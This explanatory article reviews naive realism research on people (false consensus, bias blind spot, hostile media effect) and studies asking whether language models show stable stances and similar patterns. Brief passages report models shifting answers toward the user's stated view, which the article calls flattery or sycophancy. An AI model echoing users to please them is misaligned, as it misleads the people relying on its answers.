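# Do language models treat their own view as objective when judging contested disputes?

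## What is naive realism, and how is it measured in people?

In social psychology, naive realism is the assumption that you see matters objectively, so people who disagree with you must be uninformed, irrational or biased. (Philosophers use the same phrase for a theory of perception.) The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward gave the idea its standard form in the mid-1990s. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show something similar on contested questions, where informed people disagree and no accepted method settles the answer. The relevant tests borrow from earlier psychology experiments on people.

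Two letters to *Time* magazine from 1980, reprinted in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), show the pattern. Both readers thought an article by Laurence Barrett about Ronald Reagan, then a candidate for US president, was biased, but in opposite directions. One called it "a slick hatchet job" that only pretended to be objective. The other thought Barrett had glossed over Reagan's fatal flaws, and asked why the magazine didn't just endorse him. Neither seems to have considered that their own views might help explain why they disagreed with the article, and each would presumably have found the other's letter as slanted as the article.

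Ross and Ward's account breaks this habit of mind into three tenets, which Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, restate roughly as follows:

1. I see things as they are.
2. Other reasonable people, given the same information, will see them as I do.
3. People who don't are uninformed, biased, or in the grip of some peculiarity of character.

When someone disagrees with them, people usually assume at first that the other person lacks some piece of information, and they expect to correct this easily. When that fails, they turn to less charitable explanations, such as bias. Erika Weisz and Sarah Stamper, writing in Nautilus, recall that Ross liked to quote the comedian George Carlin on driving, who said that anyone slower than you is an idiot and anyone faster is a maniac. Drivers who think this way treat their own speed as the standard for judging everyone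 else's.

### False consensus

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) tested something very close to the expectation that others will agree, well before the three tenets were listed. The researchers asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each student decided privately and then estimated how many of their peers would agree. On average, students who agreed estimated 62 percent, and those who refused estimated 33 percent.

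That gap, in which people who choose an option give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it, is called the false consensus effect. Ross and his co-authors also found the effect with hypothetical choices, such as whether to contest a speeding ticket, and with a questionnaire on personal traits, habits and expectations. The difference was in the predicted direction for 32 of the questionnaire's 34 items. It was statistically significant for only half of the 34, even by a lenient standard, and for none of the questions about everyday activities like playing tennis.

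The false consensus effect is relative. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would do the same, and the effect predicts only that the walker will think it less unusual than other people do. The gap between the two groups' estimates doesn't show which group is wrong, or even that it is a mistake to use one's own choice as evidence about other people's.

In the second half of the same experiment, which is mentioned less often, students also judged the character of one person who had supposedly agreed to wear the board and one who had supposedly refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. So students tended to treat a choice unlike their own as a clue to personality, which is closer to the third tenet than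 the percentages are.

The best evidence connecting this effect with naive realism is a 1990 follow-up by Thomas Gilovich, which Pronin and colleagues describe. The effect was larger on questions that leave room for interpretation (do you have trouble controlling your temper?) than on questions that leave little (football or basketball?). One would expect this result if people forget that they have interpreted the question and mistake their own reading for the question itself.

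### The bias blind spot

In the next measure, people compare themselves with others. For *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions called them "effects" or "tendencies" instead of "biases". The students rated on a nine-point scale how much they showed each tendency themselves and how much the average American did. On average, they rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

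Students at a selective university might think they are less biased than the average American for reasons that have little to do with naive realism, and they might be right. The researchers therefore asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but remained (5.05 for themselves against 5.85 for their classmates), although only four of the eight biases showed a reliable difference individually. Travellers waiting for flights at San Francisco airport also rated themselves less biased than the other travellers there that day.

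The students did, however, rate themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings in themselves sooner or later, but nobody feels a halo effect happening (the tendency to let a liking for someone colour every other judgment of them). Pronin, Gilovich and Ross call the underlying error the introspection illusion. People look inward for signs of bias, find none and conclude that they are unbiased, while they judge everyone else by behaviour, circumstances and general theories of human nature. The researchers concede that vanity also plays a part. In the airport survey, the biases that people failed to notice in themselves were mostly also the more embarrassing ones, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

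Telling people about a bias does little to make them see it in themselves. In another study, 91 students compared themselves with their fellow students on six traits, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and were asked how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they had been too generous. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and a few thought they had been too modest.

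The last study in the paper created a real disagreement between participants. Pairs of students took a test of "social intelligence" and received made-up scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score found the test more valid than the student with the low score did. The students in those pairs then saw both sets of answers. They thought the score had swayed their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own (3.57). A second question asked directly about a "self-protective" tendency, and the gap there was smaller and could be due to chance.

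Later researchers turned the surveys into a standard score. In the version on the scale sheet *Bias blind spot*, people rate themselves and the average American on 14 biases, from 1 to 7, and the score is the mean difference:

score = (1/14) × Σ (rating of the average American − rating of oneself)

A positive score from one person is weak evidence of error, since some people are less biased than average. A positive average across a class is evidence of error, because the students cannot, on average, be less biased than the class average. A single language model's score is like one person's, so a positive score alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong about its own bias.

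### Bias attributed in proportion to disagreement

The sharpest prediction of naive realism concerns what people conclude about someone who disagrees with them. Two studies that Pronin and colleagues report in the 2004 paper test this prediction directly.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, respondents chose among five positions on US policy toward Afghanistan, from all-out war on terrorism to relying entirely on diplomacy. Half of them then rated how strongly eight factors had shaped their own position, the position they found next most acceptable, and the one they found least acceptable. Four factors were respectable, such as logic or knowledge of the region, and four were biases, such as wishful thinking and ideological rigidity. The other half did the same, but rated *other people* who shared their position instead of themselves.

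The two halves gave similar answers. Respondents credited like-minded strangers with good reasons about as much as they credited themselves. They saw more bias behind the next most acceptable position, and much more behind the least acceptable one. This counts against the idea that people are simply flattering themselves, because they judged strangers who agreed with them about as favorably, though they could still be flattering their own side.

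In the other study, Stanford undergraduates wrote down their views on ten subjects, including capital punishment, abortion rights and Hillary Clinton. The researchers then redistributed the sheets so that each student judged an anonymous peer's views. The more a student disagreed with the peer, the less the student attributed the peer's views to good reasons rather than biases (a correlation of −.47).

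In the breakdown of that number, greater disagreement went with a large drop in the good reasons students granted (−.58) and only a slight rise in the bias they alleged (.18). A test that counts only open accusations of bias would therefore miss most of the effect. Students who saw more disagreement also rated their own views as slightly less well founded (.26), which a complete naive realist wouldn't do.

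A third study, by Joyce Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross, had Arab and Jewish students, white and minority students, and varsity and intramural athletes rate how belonging to a group affects a person's ability to reason about an issue that concerns it. Each group thought that belonging to it enlightened people more, and biased them less, than belonging to the opposite group.

All of this work was still unpublished in 2004, and much of it used students at elite American universities, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the direction of the results. The studies also don't show that the raters were wrong about any particular opponent, since sometimes the other person is biased. It is hard to say when disagreement alone justifies inferring bias.

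### The hostile media effect

Barrett's two critics were an anecdote, so Vallone, Ross and Lepper sought better evidence by telephoning 160 registered voters three days before the 1980 election. Two thirds thought the media had been fair, but 89 percent of those who saw favouritism thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, when few participants still cared about it, the researchers tried and failed to reproduce the result with particular newspaper and magazine articles.

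After the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Beirut, the researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of television news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students gave it 6.7.

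The two sides also remembered the programmes differently. Pro-Arab students recalled 42 percent of the references to Israel as favourable, compared with 16 percent for pro-Israeli students. But when Vallone and colleagues adjusted statistically for what each student thought the programmes contained, the two sides still disagreed about whether that content was fair. A viewer who believes the truth is one-sided will object to a mixed report even after agreeing that it is mixed. Partisans who rated themselves better informed saw the most bias against their side.

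The two sides cannot both be right about the coverage, but the study had no independent measure of fairness, so it cannot show whether either is. The neutral students' ratings are limited evidence that the coverage leaned, because although the group, at 3.8, was closer to the pro-Israeli students, this came from the neutrals who knew least about the conflict. Those who knew as much as a typical partisan fell about midway between the two sides.

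### Why the measures can come apart

Psychologists treat these findings as offshoots of one assumption, but a person can easily show one of them without the others. Suppose a woman guesses that 70 percent of her town shares her view on school funding, when the true figure is 50 percent. She overestimates agreement, perhaps because she mostly meets people like herself, which is one of the causes that Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* lists. She may still think that the other 30 percent have good reasons for their view. A lone dissenter, by contrast, can know that nearly everyone disagrees with him and attribute their disagreement to propaganda.

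Partisans manage a stranger combination. Chambers, Baron and Inman, in *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, found that people on either side of the abortion debate, and of politics more broadly, exaggerate how far their opponents' opinions differ from their own. So it is possible to overestimate how many people are on one's side and also how far away everyone else is. The students who watched the Beirut coverage add a further wrinkle. Both camps expected it to turn neutral viewers *against* them, which is hardly what one would predict from people who assume that reasonable observers will agree with them. (Presumably they thought that neutral viewers would agree if someone gave them the real facts.)

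The blind spot score has a different weakness, in that it needs no disagreement at all. Simple conceit could produce it.

Only one of these measures, whether people attribute more bias to others as disagreement grows, tests the core of naive realism. The study with the social intelligence test comes close because the two partners had actually reached opposite verdicts. The hostile media effect applies the same logic to a third party who is supposed to be neutral. False consensus and the general blind spot surveys measure things that naive realism would help explain but that could have other causes. The same distinction applies to language models. A model that overestimates how many people share its answer has shown something close to naive realism, but a test of naive realism itself would also need to examine how the model treats people who disagree.

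### From disagreement to conflict

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, argue that seeing an opponent as biased turns disagreement into conflict. Their studies first confirmed that people see those who disagree with them as biased. They then found that this perception statistically accounted for the link between disagreeing with someone and choosing a more aggressive approach to them. Because that correlation could have other causes, they also manipulated the perception directly, and people led to see an adversary as biased responded in a more conflictual way. Kennedy and Pronin describe a spiral in which acting aggressively gives the other side more reason to see bias.

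People don't try to reason with someone they think is beyond reason. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross write that parties who hear each other's grievances may decide that the other side is lying for advantage or, perhaps worse, sincerely believes what it says. They may then conclude that negotiation is pointless and only force will work. Parties to a conflict may also value an offer less because of who is making it, which Ross calls reactive devaluation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*. Vallone, Ross and Lepper expected even impartial referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators to face the same charges of bias as the television networks.

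Brief interventions seem to reduce some of this. Weisz and Stamper describe a 2014 experiment in which Israelis and Palestinians read a short passage explaining naive realism. Afterwards they reported more openness to learning about the other side's view, especially those with hawkish politics. Reporting openness just after reading a passage is still far from making a concession. In Northern Ireland, Ross and his colleagues used a more demanding exercise in which each side had to keep trying to state the other's position until the other side accepted the statement as accurate.

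### What a language model is

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes down the sum

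−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is large when the model gives low probability to what people in fact wrote. To produce an answer, a computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the picking usually involves chance, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

Naive realism is common in human writing, and both letters to *Time* show it. A model that predicts such writing well must be able to continue either letter convincingly. Human patterns of blame in its output would therefore be unsurprising, but they wouldn't show that either letter expresses the model's own view.

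Developers then put the model through post-training, which shapes how it answers and what it declines to say. They train it on sample conversations, have people or other models compare its answers, and adjust it toward the kind these raters prefer. For work with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, they can reward correct solutions. Developers often use post-training to steer a model away from taking sides on divisive political subjects. This complicates every measure borrowed from psychology. Pronin and her co-authors point out that people who begin a remark with "I may be biased, but" are often saying it for the audience's benefit. A model may use that phrase, or "reasonable people disagree", only because raters liked such phrases, so the words are weak evidence of how it will treat an argument against its usual answer.

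A model's answers also depend heavily on the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A company can add standing instructions that the user never sees. A prompt can also give the model a persona to adopt, such as a retired police officer or a climate activist, and the answers will often shift to match. An experimenter who wants to know a model's default answer therefore has to ask many times and in many wordings.

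Researchers and companies also use models as judges. A large language model (LLM) judge scores one text or picks the better of two, often using written criteria. Such judges grade other models' answers in tests and supply some of the comparisons used in post-training, because they are much cheaper and faster than people. Anyone can check a judge's verdicts when the task has a known solution, but contested questions don't have one.

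## In what sense does a language model have a view of its own?

Naive realism concerns how people treat those who disagree with them, so a test of it must start with a view that someone could disagree with. The Stanford students could write down what they thought about capital punishment, but a language model's answer may change between runs or when the question is reworded.

Researchers therefore look for a stance, an answer that a model gives consistently to a contested question across repeated runs and rewordings. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the model believes anything. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compare finding a model's stance with working out legislators' ideology from their votes. They add that people have reasons to keep their opinions consistent with one another, such as party loyalty or concern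 for their reputation. Models have none of these reasons, so any consistency they show is a by-product of training. Researchers need to find a stance before they can test for naive realism.

### How researchers establish a stance

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 1,367 short moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them one action was plainly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian rather than hitting them. In the other 680 neither was, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. Forced choice, in which the model has to pick one of two options, makes answers easy to count, but it can also make a model state a preference when it would otherwise have only discussed both sides.

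A single answer could be due to chance or phrasing. Scherrer and colleagues therefore wrote each question in six forms (three phrasings, each with the two actions in both orders) and collected several answers to each. Averaging over the forms estimates how often the model would pick an action when given one of them at random. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models had no clear preference. Some did, and GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 agreed with one another especially strongly.

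Another check is to ask the question in reverse as well. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked models whether Russia was justified in starting its 2022 campaign against Ukraine, and whether it was unjustified. If a model says yes to both, its answers are evidence only that it tends to say yes.

Some researchers also discard questions on which a model's answer changes. For an experiment on debate in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 questions to four models five times each, reworded them, and kept only the 145 on which all four models stuck to their usual answers. This gives an experimenter clear stances to work with, but it leaves out the questions on which the models' answers are less stable.

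### The entropy of repeated answers

Entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers vary. If p(a) is the share of runs in which the model gives answer a, then

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The unit is the bit. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and with two possible answers the score can't exceed 1. For ten runs that split 9 to 1,

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47

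and for ten runs that split 5 to 5,

H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

The second model might as well be tossing a coin. The first has a usual answer, although 0.47 makes it sound half undecided. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) makes the same complaint about one dissenting answer in nine, and also objects that the calculation counts only the top answer each time, so two opposite answers score the same whether the model was sure of them or not. (With natural logarithms, which *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses, the same two splits come out as 0.33 and 0.69.)

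Pooling answers across wordings can hide whether a model answers at random or changes its answer with the wording. If a model answers yes all five times to one wording and no all five times to another, the pooled entropy is 1 bit, the same as for the coin-tosser, but the entropy within each wording is 0. Scherrer and colleagues can distinguish the two models because they compute the average entropy within wordings separately from the consistency between them. Neither model has a stance, even though the second always gives the same answer to the same wording.

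Entropy also helps distinguish consistently neutral answers from scattered answers that average out to neutral. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had models rate their agreement with statements from −2 to +2. A model that always answers 0 and a model that spreads its answers evenly over all five options both average 0, but the first has an entropy of 0 bits and the second 2.32. Neutral averages from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen came mostly from scattered answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok gave neutral answers.

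### The case against stable views

According to *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a model's measured political position can change with the wording, the answer format, the order of the options, the persona, who the user appears to be and the version of the model. Some of these effects are hard to reconcile with having a view at all. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini's answers shifted toward whichever option came first by up to 15.8 percentage points when the prompt asked for an open restatement, but toward whichever came last by up to 23.3 points when it asked for yes or no. Order mostly had little effect on the other models in that study, so this is a weakness of particular models.

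The views a model expresses also depend on the questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave the same models both 67 policy questions from a Swiss voting guide and a set of real Swiss referendum proposals. The models leaned progressive on the voting guide questions and were near the centre on the referendum proposals.

The wording of prompts can also make a model appear to have a stance it doesn't have. Many studies use templates, which are fixed sentences such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" with a phrase inserted for X. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared templates with prompts that another model wrote to imitate real users' messages. Human raters found the imitations about as realistic as the real messages. Three LLM judges scored the replies from −2 to +2, with negative scores on climate change meaning that a reply sided with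 urgent action. On neutral requests for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini's replies averaged −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with the realistic prompts.

Across 18 neutral combinations of topic and request type, replies to templates averaged 0.48 points from neutral, against 0.07 for the realistic prompts. Most of the gap came from climate change and the war in Ukraine. Chalkidis attributes it to the phrases used to fill in the templates. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" was meant to be neutral, but the model seems to have treated it as implying that the problem is serious. On those two topics, a researcher using templates would have credited the model with opinions that came largely from the researcher's own phrasing.

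The language of a prompt can also change the stance a model takes. Alali and colleagues put 24 political questions to nine models and tested how translation, among other changes, affected the answers. On seven disputes between countries with different languages, the stance reversed between the two languages in 36.7 percent of cases. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when prompted in Greek and with Turkey when prompted in Turkish.

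The stance stayed the same under every variation in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and question, a little over half. That count includes easy questions, such as whether women should have the same rights as men. But each variation had only three answers per language, so some of the apparent changes could be due to chance.

Models also change their answers when presented with counterarguments. In tests by Alali and colleagues, GPT-5 answered that demands for democracy were the main driver of the Arab Spring, but gave the opposite answer when the question opened with a brief counterargument. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions with other companies' models for ten rounds. GPT-5 then changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 percent. Even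 without a debate, Grok 4 changed its answer on 27.2 percent of survey questions after reading long political texts.

A model's stated view can shift after it reads a debate between copies of itself. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) asked a model how far it agreed with a statement, from −10 to 10. Two more copies then argued opposite sides in a four-turn debate, and the first copy answered again after reading it. Depending on the model and the language, the average shift ranged from 0.28 to 8.82 points, while rewording the question alone moved answers by 0.09 to 2.19 points. GPT-4 and Qwen moved less than Llama and Mistral. Many of the fair debates pushed the model further in the direction it already leaned, so a large shift doesn't always mean a change of side. The models tested are now old.

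Twenty people read debates of the same kind and were generally harder to persuade, and none changed their answer on abortion by even a point.

But persuasion is weaker evidence than order effects that a model has no view of its own. Someone who changes their mind after ten rounds of argument had a view to begin with, whereas swapping the first and last options gives no reason to change an answer.

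### The case for a default position

Some models' answers hardly vary when a researcher repeats the same prompt. Aldahoul and colleagues tested 43 models on votes in Congress, Supreme Court cases and survey questions, and found nearly perfect agreement between repeated runs. Much of that agreement was due to their setting the models' temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero. Shuffling the answer options was a stronger test, and it also made little difference for all but the smallest model.

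Better evidence comes from simulated discussions. Researchers give copies of one model different opinions, let them exchange messages and record their final opinions. If the model has no leaning of its own, the final opinions should depend on the ones the copies started with.

In the DeGroot model, the simplest classical theory of such discussions, each participant repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the opinions around them, and the group settles on a weighted average of its starting opinions. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested this with 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash over 80 rounds. The copies usually came to agree, but the DeGroot model correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against only 32 percent of the time, about as well as guessing. Groups that began against bitcoin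 stayed against it, while groups that began in favour could turn against it. On veganism, groups tended to move in favour instead.

This shows that averaging fails, but not what takes its place. Brockers and colleagues had two copies of a model discuss 12 topics for five rounds and split each change of opinion into separate pulls. In simplified form,

change in opinion = α × (partner's opinion − own opinion) + β × (b − own opinion) + other pulls

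where b is a position that belongs to the model and the topic. The other pulls are a tendency to agree with any statement and the influence of whoever spoke first. To tell the pull toward b from mere agreeableness, they asked about each statement in both a normal and a negated form ("Abortions should be legal", "Abortions should not be legal"). A model drawn to a position on abortion gives opposite answers to the two, and an agreeable one says yes to both.

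In all six models, the pull toward b explained more on its own than any other pull. The value of b also tended to lie near the answer the model gave when it was assigned no opinion, which is the best reason to regard the drift as a return to the model's own stance. But in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the partner's influence was at least as strong, and the two copies of Grok stayed about as far apart as they began.

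Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull in networks of 30 copies discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. Leaving aside a term for favouring like-minded neighbours, which made little difference, their equation is

next opinion = λₐ × (average of own and neighbours' opinions) + λ₀ × starting opinion + λ_b × b

with weights that add up to 1. Including b cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 percent, while the weight on the starting opinion, λ₀, never exceeded 0.04.

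For Llama 3.1 on climate change, the fitted values were roughly λ₀ = 0.02, λ_b = 0.31 and b = 0.68, on a scale from −1 to 1. If every copy starts with the same opinion, averaging changes nothing, and the group settles at

(λ₀ × starting opinion + λ_b × b) / (λ₀ + λ_b)

That comes to about 0.57 if they all start fully opposed and about 0.70 if they all start fully in favour, so the assigned opinion has little effect on the final one. But Probine and colleagues warn that b may also include effects of the prompts and of the software that scores the messages, so it doesn't measure the model's stance alone.

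Removing the discussion separates drift from social influence more directly. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave moderately opinionated personas to ten copies of a model and surveyed them 20 times about subsidies for electric cars, with and without discussion. The standard deviation of their opinions began at 0.47. Without discussion, it fell to 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 and rose to 0.60 for GPT-4.1. With discussion, it ended at 0.16 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.34 for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5's copies converged just as much without discussion, so their convergence with it doesn't show that they persuaded one another. GPT-4.1's copies moved apart without discussion, which is hard to explain if they were all drifting toward a single position.

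Strongly committed personas behaved differently. Without discussion, every copy stayed on its assigned side in all five models tested. Discussion changed this for Claude Opus 5, with only 60 percent of its copies staying on their side. The copies may have been compromising with one another rather than returning to a default. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, also found that groups of five identical agents largely fit a classical model with no shared position. Some models seem to have a default position on some topics, but an experimenter has to measure it each time.

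### Four answers to the same question

Even a stable answer may not be the model's own. A model that is simply asked whether governments should subsidise electric cars gives its default answer. If it is told to play the head of a taxpayers' union, it gives that persona's answer. If it is asked what most people think, it has to guess at public opinion. And if the user starts by saying that subsidies are a waste of money, the model's reply may just reflect the user's view.

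Researchers often want one of the last three, and that is fine. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) asks which of two government agencies "is perceived to be more liberal", a question about other people's perceptions. Reading such an answer as the model's stance is a mistake.

Suppose a model playing a climate activist says that its opponents are dupes of the oil companies. The model may be accurately portraying an activist who is a naive realist, or it may be producing a caricature. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared personas with real survey participants and found that GPT-5.1's personas went wrong mainly on five questions about the competence, honesty and reasoning of the opposing party. A test of naive realism would use the same kind of questions. An experimenter who assigns the model a choice, instead of finding out what it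 would choose, has a similar problem.

A model's guesses about public opinion complicate tests of the false consensus effect. If a model picks an option because it guesses that most people would, it will also estimate that most people agree, since the choice and the estimate come from the same guess. A model that chooses by chance, giving each of two answers half the time, might also estimate 60 percent agreement with whichever answer it has just given, because it continues its own text consistently. Across many runs, this would look just like the false consensus effect in people, but the model would have no stance whose popularity it could overestimate.

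If a model's answer only echoes the user, its harsh words about people who disagree are aimed at the user's opponents and may just be flattery. Chalkidis found that GPT 5.4 mini's replies moved toward the user's side, though mostly when the model already leaned that way. In those cases, flattery and the model's own stance both favor the user's side, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

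A fair test would therefore first establish each model's default answer, without a persona or any hint of what the user thinks. It would then present the same argument, in fresh conversations, to models with different default answers. If the models that disagree with the argument rate it as more biased than the models that agree with it, the argument itself can't explain the difference.

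## Do models overestimate how many people agree with them?

Researchers have looked for a false consensus effect in language models either by giving them stories that Ross, Greene and House used with students in 1977 or by comparing the models' guesses about public opinion with real polls. Both approaches test something close to naive realism rather than naive realism itself.

### Four stories from 1977

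Choi, Hong and Kim (2025), in *People will agree what I think*, gave models four of the original stories. In the first, a professor asks a class to vote on whether to write term papers individually or in groups of three who share a grade. In the second, a shopper praises a supermarket to a stranger, learns that a crew filmed the conversation, and must decide whether to sign a release letting the chain use it in a commercial. In the third, a driver can pay or contest a speeding ticket that contains mistakes. The fourth is about a referendum on the space programme.

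The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which were among the best available in early 2024 but are now old. Each model played 40 undergraduates, who differed only in name, gender and whether they were Korean or European American. Each character chose one of the two options and then estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each one.

If μ₁ is the average estimate of option 1's popularity among those who chose it, and μ₂ is the average among those who chose option 2, the size of the effect is

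gap = μ₁ − μ₂

The table compares the models with the 1977 students. The supermarket figures are estimates of how many people would sign, and the term paper figures are estimates of how many would prefer to write alone.

| | Supermarket: signers' estimate | Refusers' estimate | Gap | Term paper: estimate by those choosing individual papers | Estimate by those choosing group papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
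| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 52.0 | 8.3 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 | 61.0 | 35.5 | 25.5 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 1.0 | 60.3 | 49.0 | 11.3 |
| Mixtral | 76.3 | 35.8 | 40.5 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 0.9 |
| Students, 1977 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 18.3 | 67.4 | 45.9 | 21.5 |

On the speeding ticket, the models' gaps ranged from 0 (Claude 3 and Llama 2) to 9.3 points (Mixtral), while the students' gap was 20.1 points. On the space programme, the models' gaps ranged from 3.3 points (Mixtral) to 20.0 (GPT-4), while the students' gap was 17.2.

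Choi and colleagues conclude that all four models show the effect, because the gap was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story. The effect was less consistent than that count suggests, since the 12 include Llama 2's one-point gap in the supermarket story, and the models matched or exceeded the students in only four combinations.

The significance test also treats the 40 characters as independent participants, but they were hardly independent. In the space story, every GPT-4 character estimated 60 percent after one choice and 40 percent after the other, so the 40 identical answers carry about as much information as one. A model would also give these answers if it habitually assigned 60 percent to whichever option it had just named.

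(The space story has a problem of its own. It describes a proposal to revive the programme, but the prompt asked whether to vote for or against a "cutback".)

### Whose choice was it?

The students in 1977 chose for themselves, but when Choi and colleagues let the models choose, all 40 characters picked the same option in 12 of the 16 combinations, so there was no second group to compare them with. The researchers instead wrote each option into the conversation as though the character had already chosen it, and asked only for the estimate.

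This changes what the experiment measures, because the model now has to guess how common signing is among the peers of a student who has signed. It can do that without having a preference of its own.

In the supermarket story, Claude 3 and Mixtral refused to sign all 40 times when they were free to choose. When a refusal was written in for them, both estimated that about 36 percent of people would sign. When a signature was written in instead, their estimates rose to 61 and 76 percent. In both cases, they estimated that most people would make the choice written in for them. One inserted line shouldn't have moved the estimates so far if they came from a settled preference for refusing.

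An appendix to the paper reports the free choices. Only four combinations had characters on both sides:

- Mixtral on the term paper had a gap of 0.3 points, with just three characters on one side.
- Claude 3 on the speeding ticket had a gap of 1.0.
- GPT-4 on the space programme had a gap of 20.0.
- Llama 2 on the space programme had a gap of 20.5.

Only the last two were statistically significant. Choi and colleagues take this as confirmation that the effect persists under free choice, but both cases come from the story with the confusing question.

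The characters' backgrounds mattered too. In the supermarket story, GPT-4's gap was 15.5 points for Korean characters and 1.0 for American ones. Real students differ in the same direction: Incheol Choi and Oona Cha, in *Cross-cultural examination of the false consensus effect* (2019), found gaps of 39.3 points among Koreans and 8.9 among Americans. GPT-4 may have been imitating how different people answer, in which case the gap belongs to the character it was playing. (Not every model followed the human pattern. On the space programme, Claude 3's gap was 1.0 for Koreans and 17.3 for Americans.)

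### What moves the gap

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues added a short paragraph between the choice and the estimate. It gave reasons for the choice, gave reasons for the opposite choice, or had nothing to do with the story. The irrelevant paragraph described unicorns riding a rainbow to an ice cream party. These are the gaps in the supermarket story:

| | No paragraph | Supporting | Opposing | Irrelevant |
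|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.3 | 20.0 | −9.5 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3 | 25.5 | 29.0 | −29.5 | 27.7 |
| Llama 2 | 1.0 | 20.0 | −3.3 | 37.0 |
| Mixtral | 40.5 | 47.9 | −33.0 | 40.0 |

The opposing paragraph reversed the gap in all four models. Characters who had supposedly signed expected fewer people to sign than characters who had supposedly refused. Across all four stories, the gap was negative in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and story and exactly zero in another 7.

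The models may have taken the inserted paragraphs as statements of the character's real choice, rather than being persuaded by them. The paragraphs were in the first person, and the researchers inserted them as the character's own explanation. After one GPT-4 character chose to sign, for example, its inserted explanation read, "I chose 'Not sign release' because your consent was not obtained". This would explain why Claude 3's gaps with opposing reasons (−29.5) and supporting reasons (29.0) were nearly equal in size but opposite in sign.

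The effect of the paragraph about unicorns is harder to explain, because unicorns should have no bearing on a model's belief about what most people would do. Adding that paragraph more than doubled GPT-4's gap, and had nearly as much effect as a paragraph of good reasons. Llama 2's increase was larger, from 1.0 without a paragraph to 37.0 with the unicorn one, but the difference was not reliable in the paper's own test.

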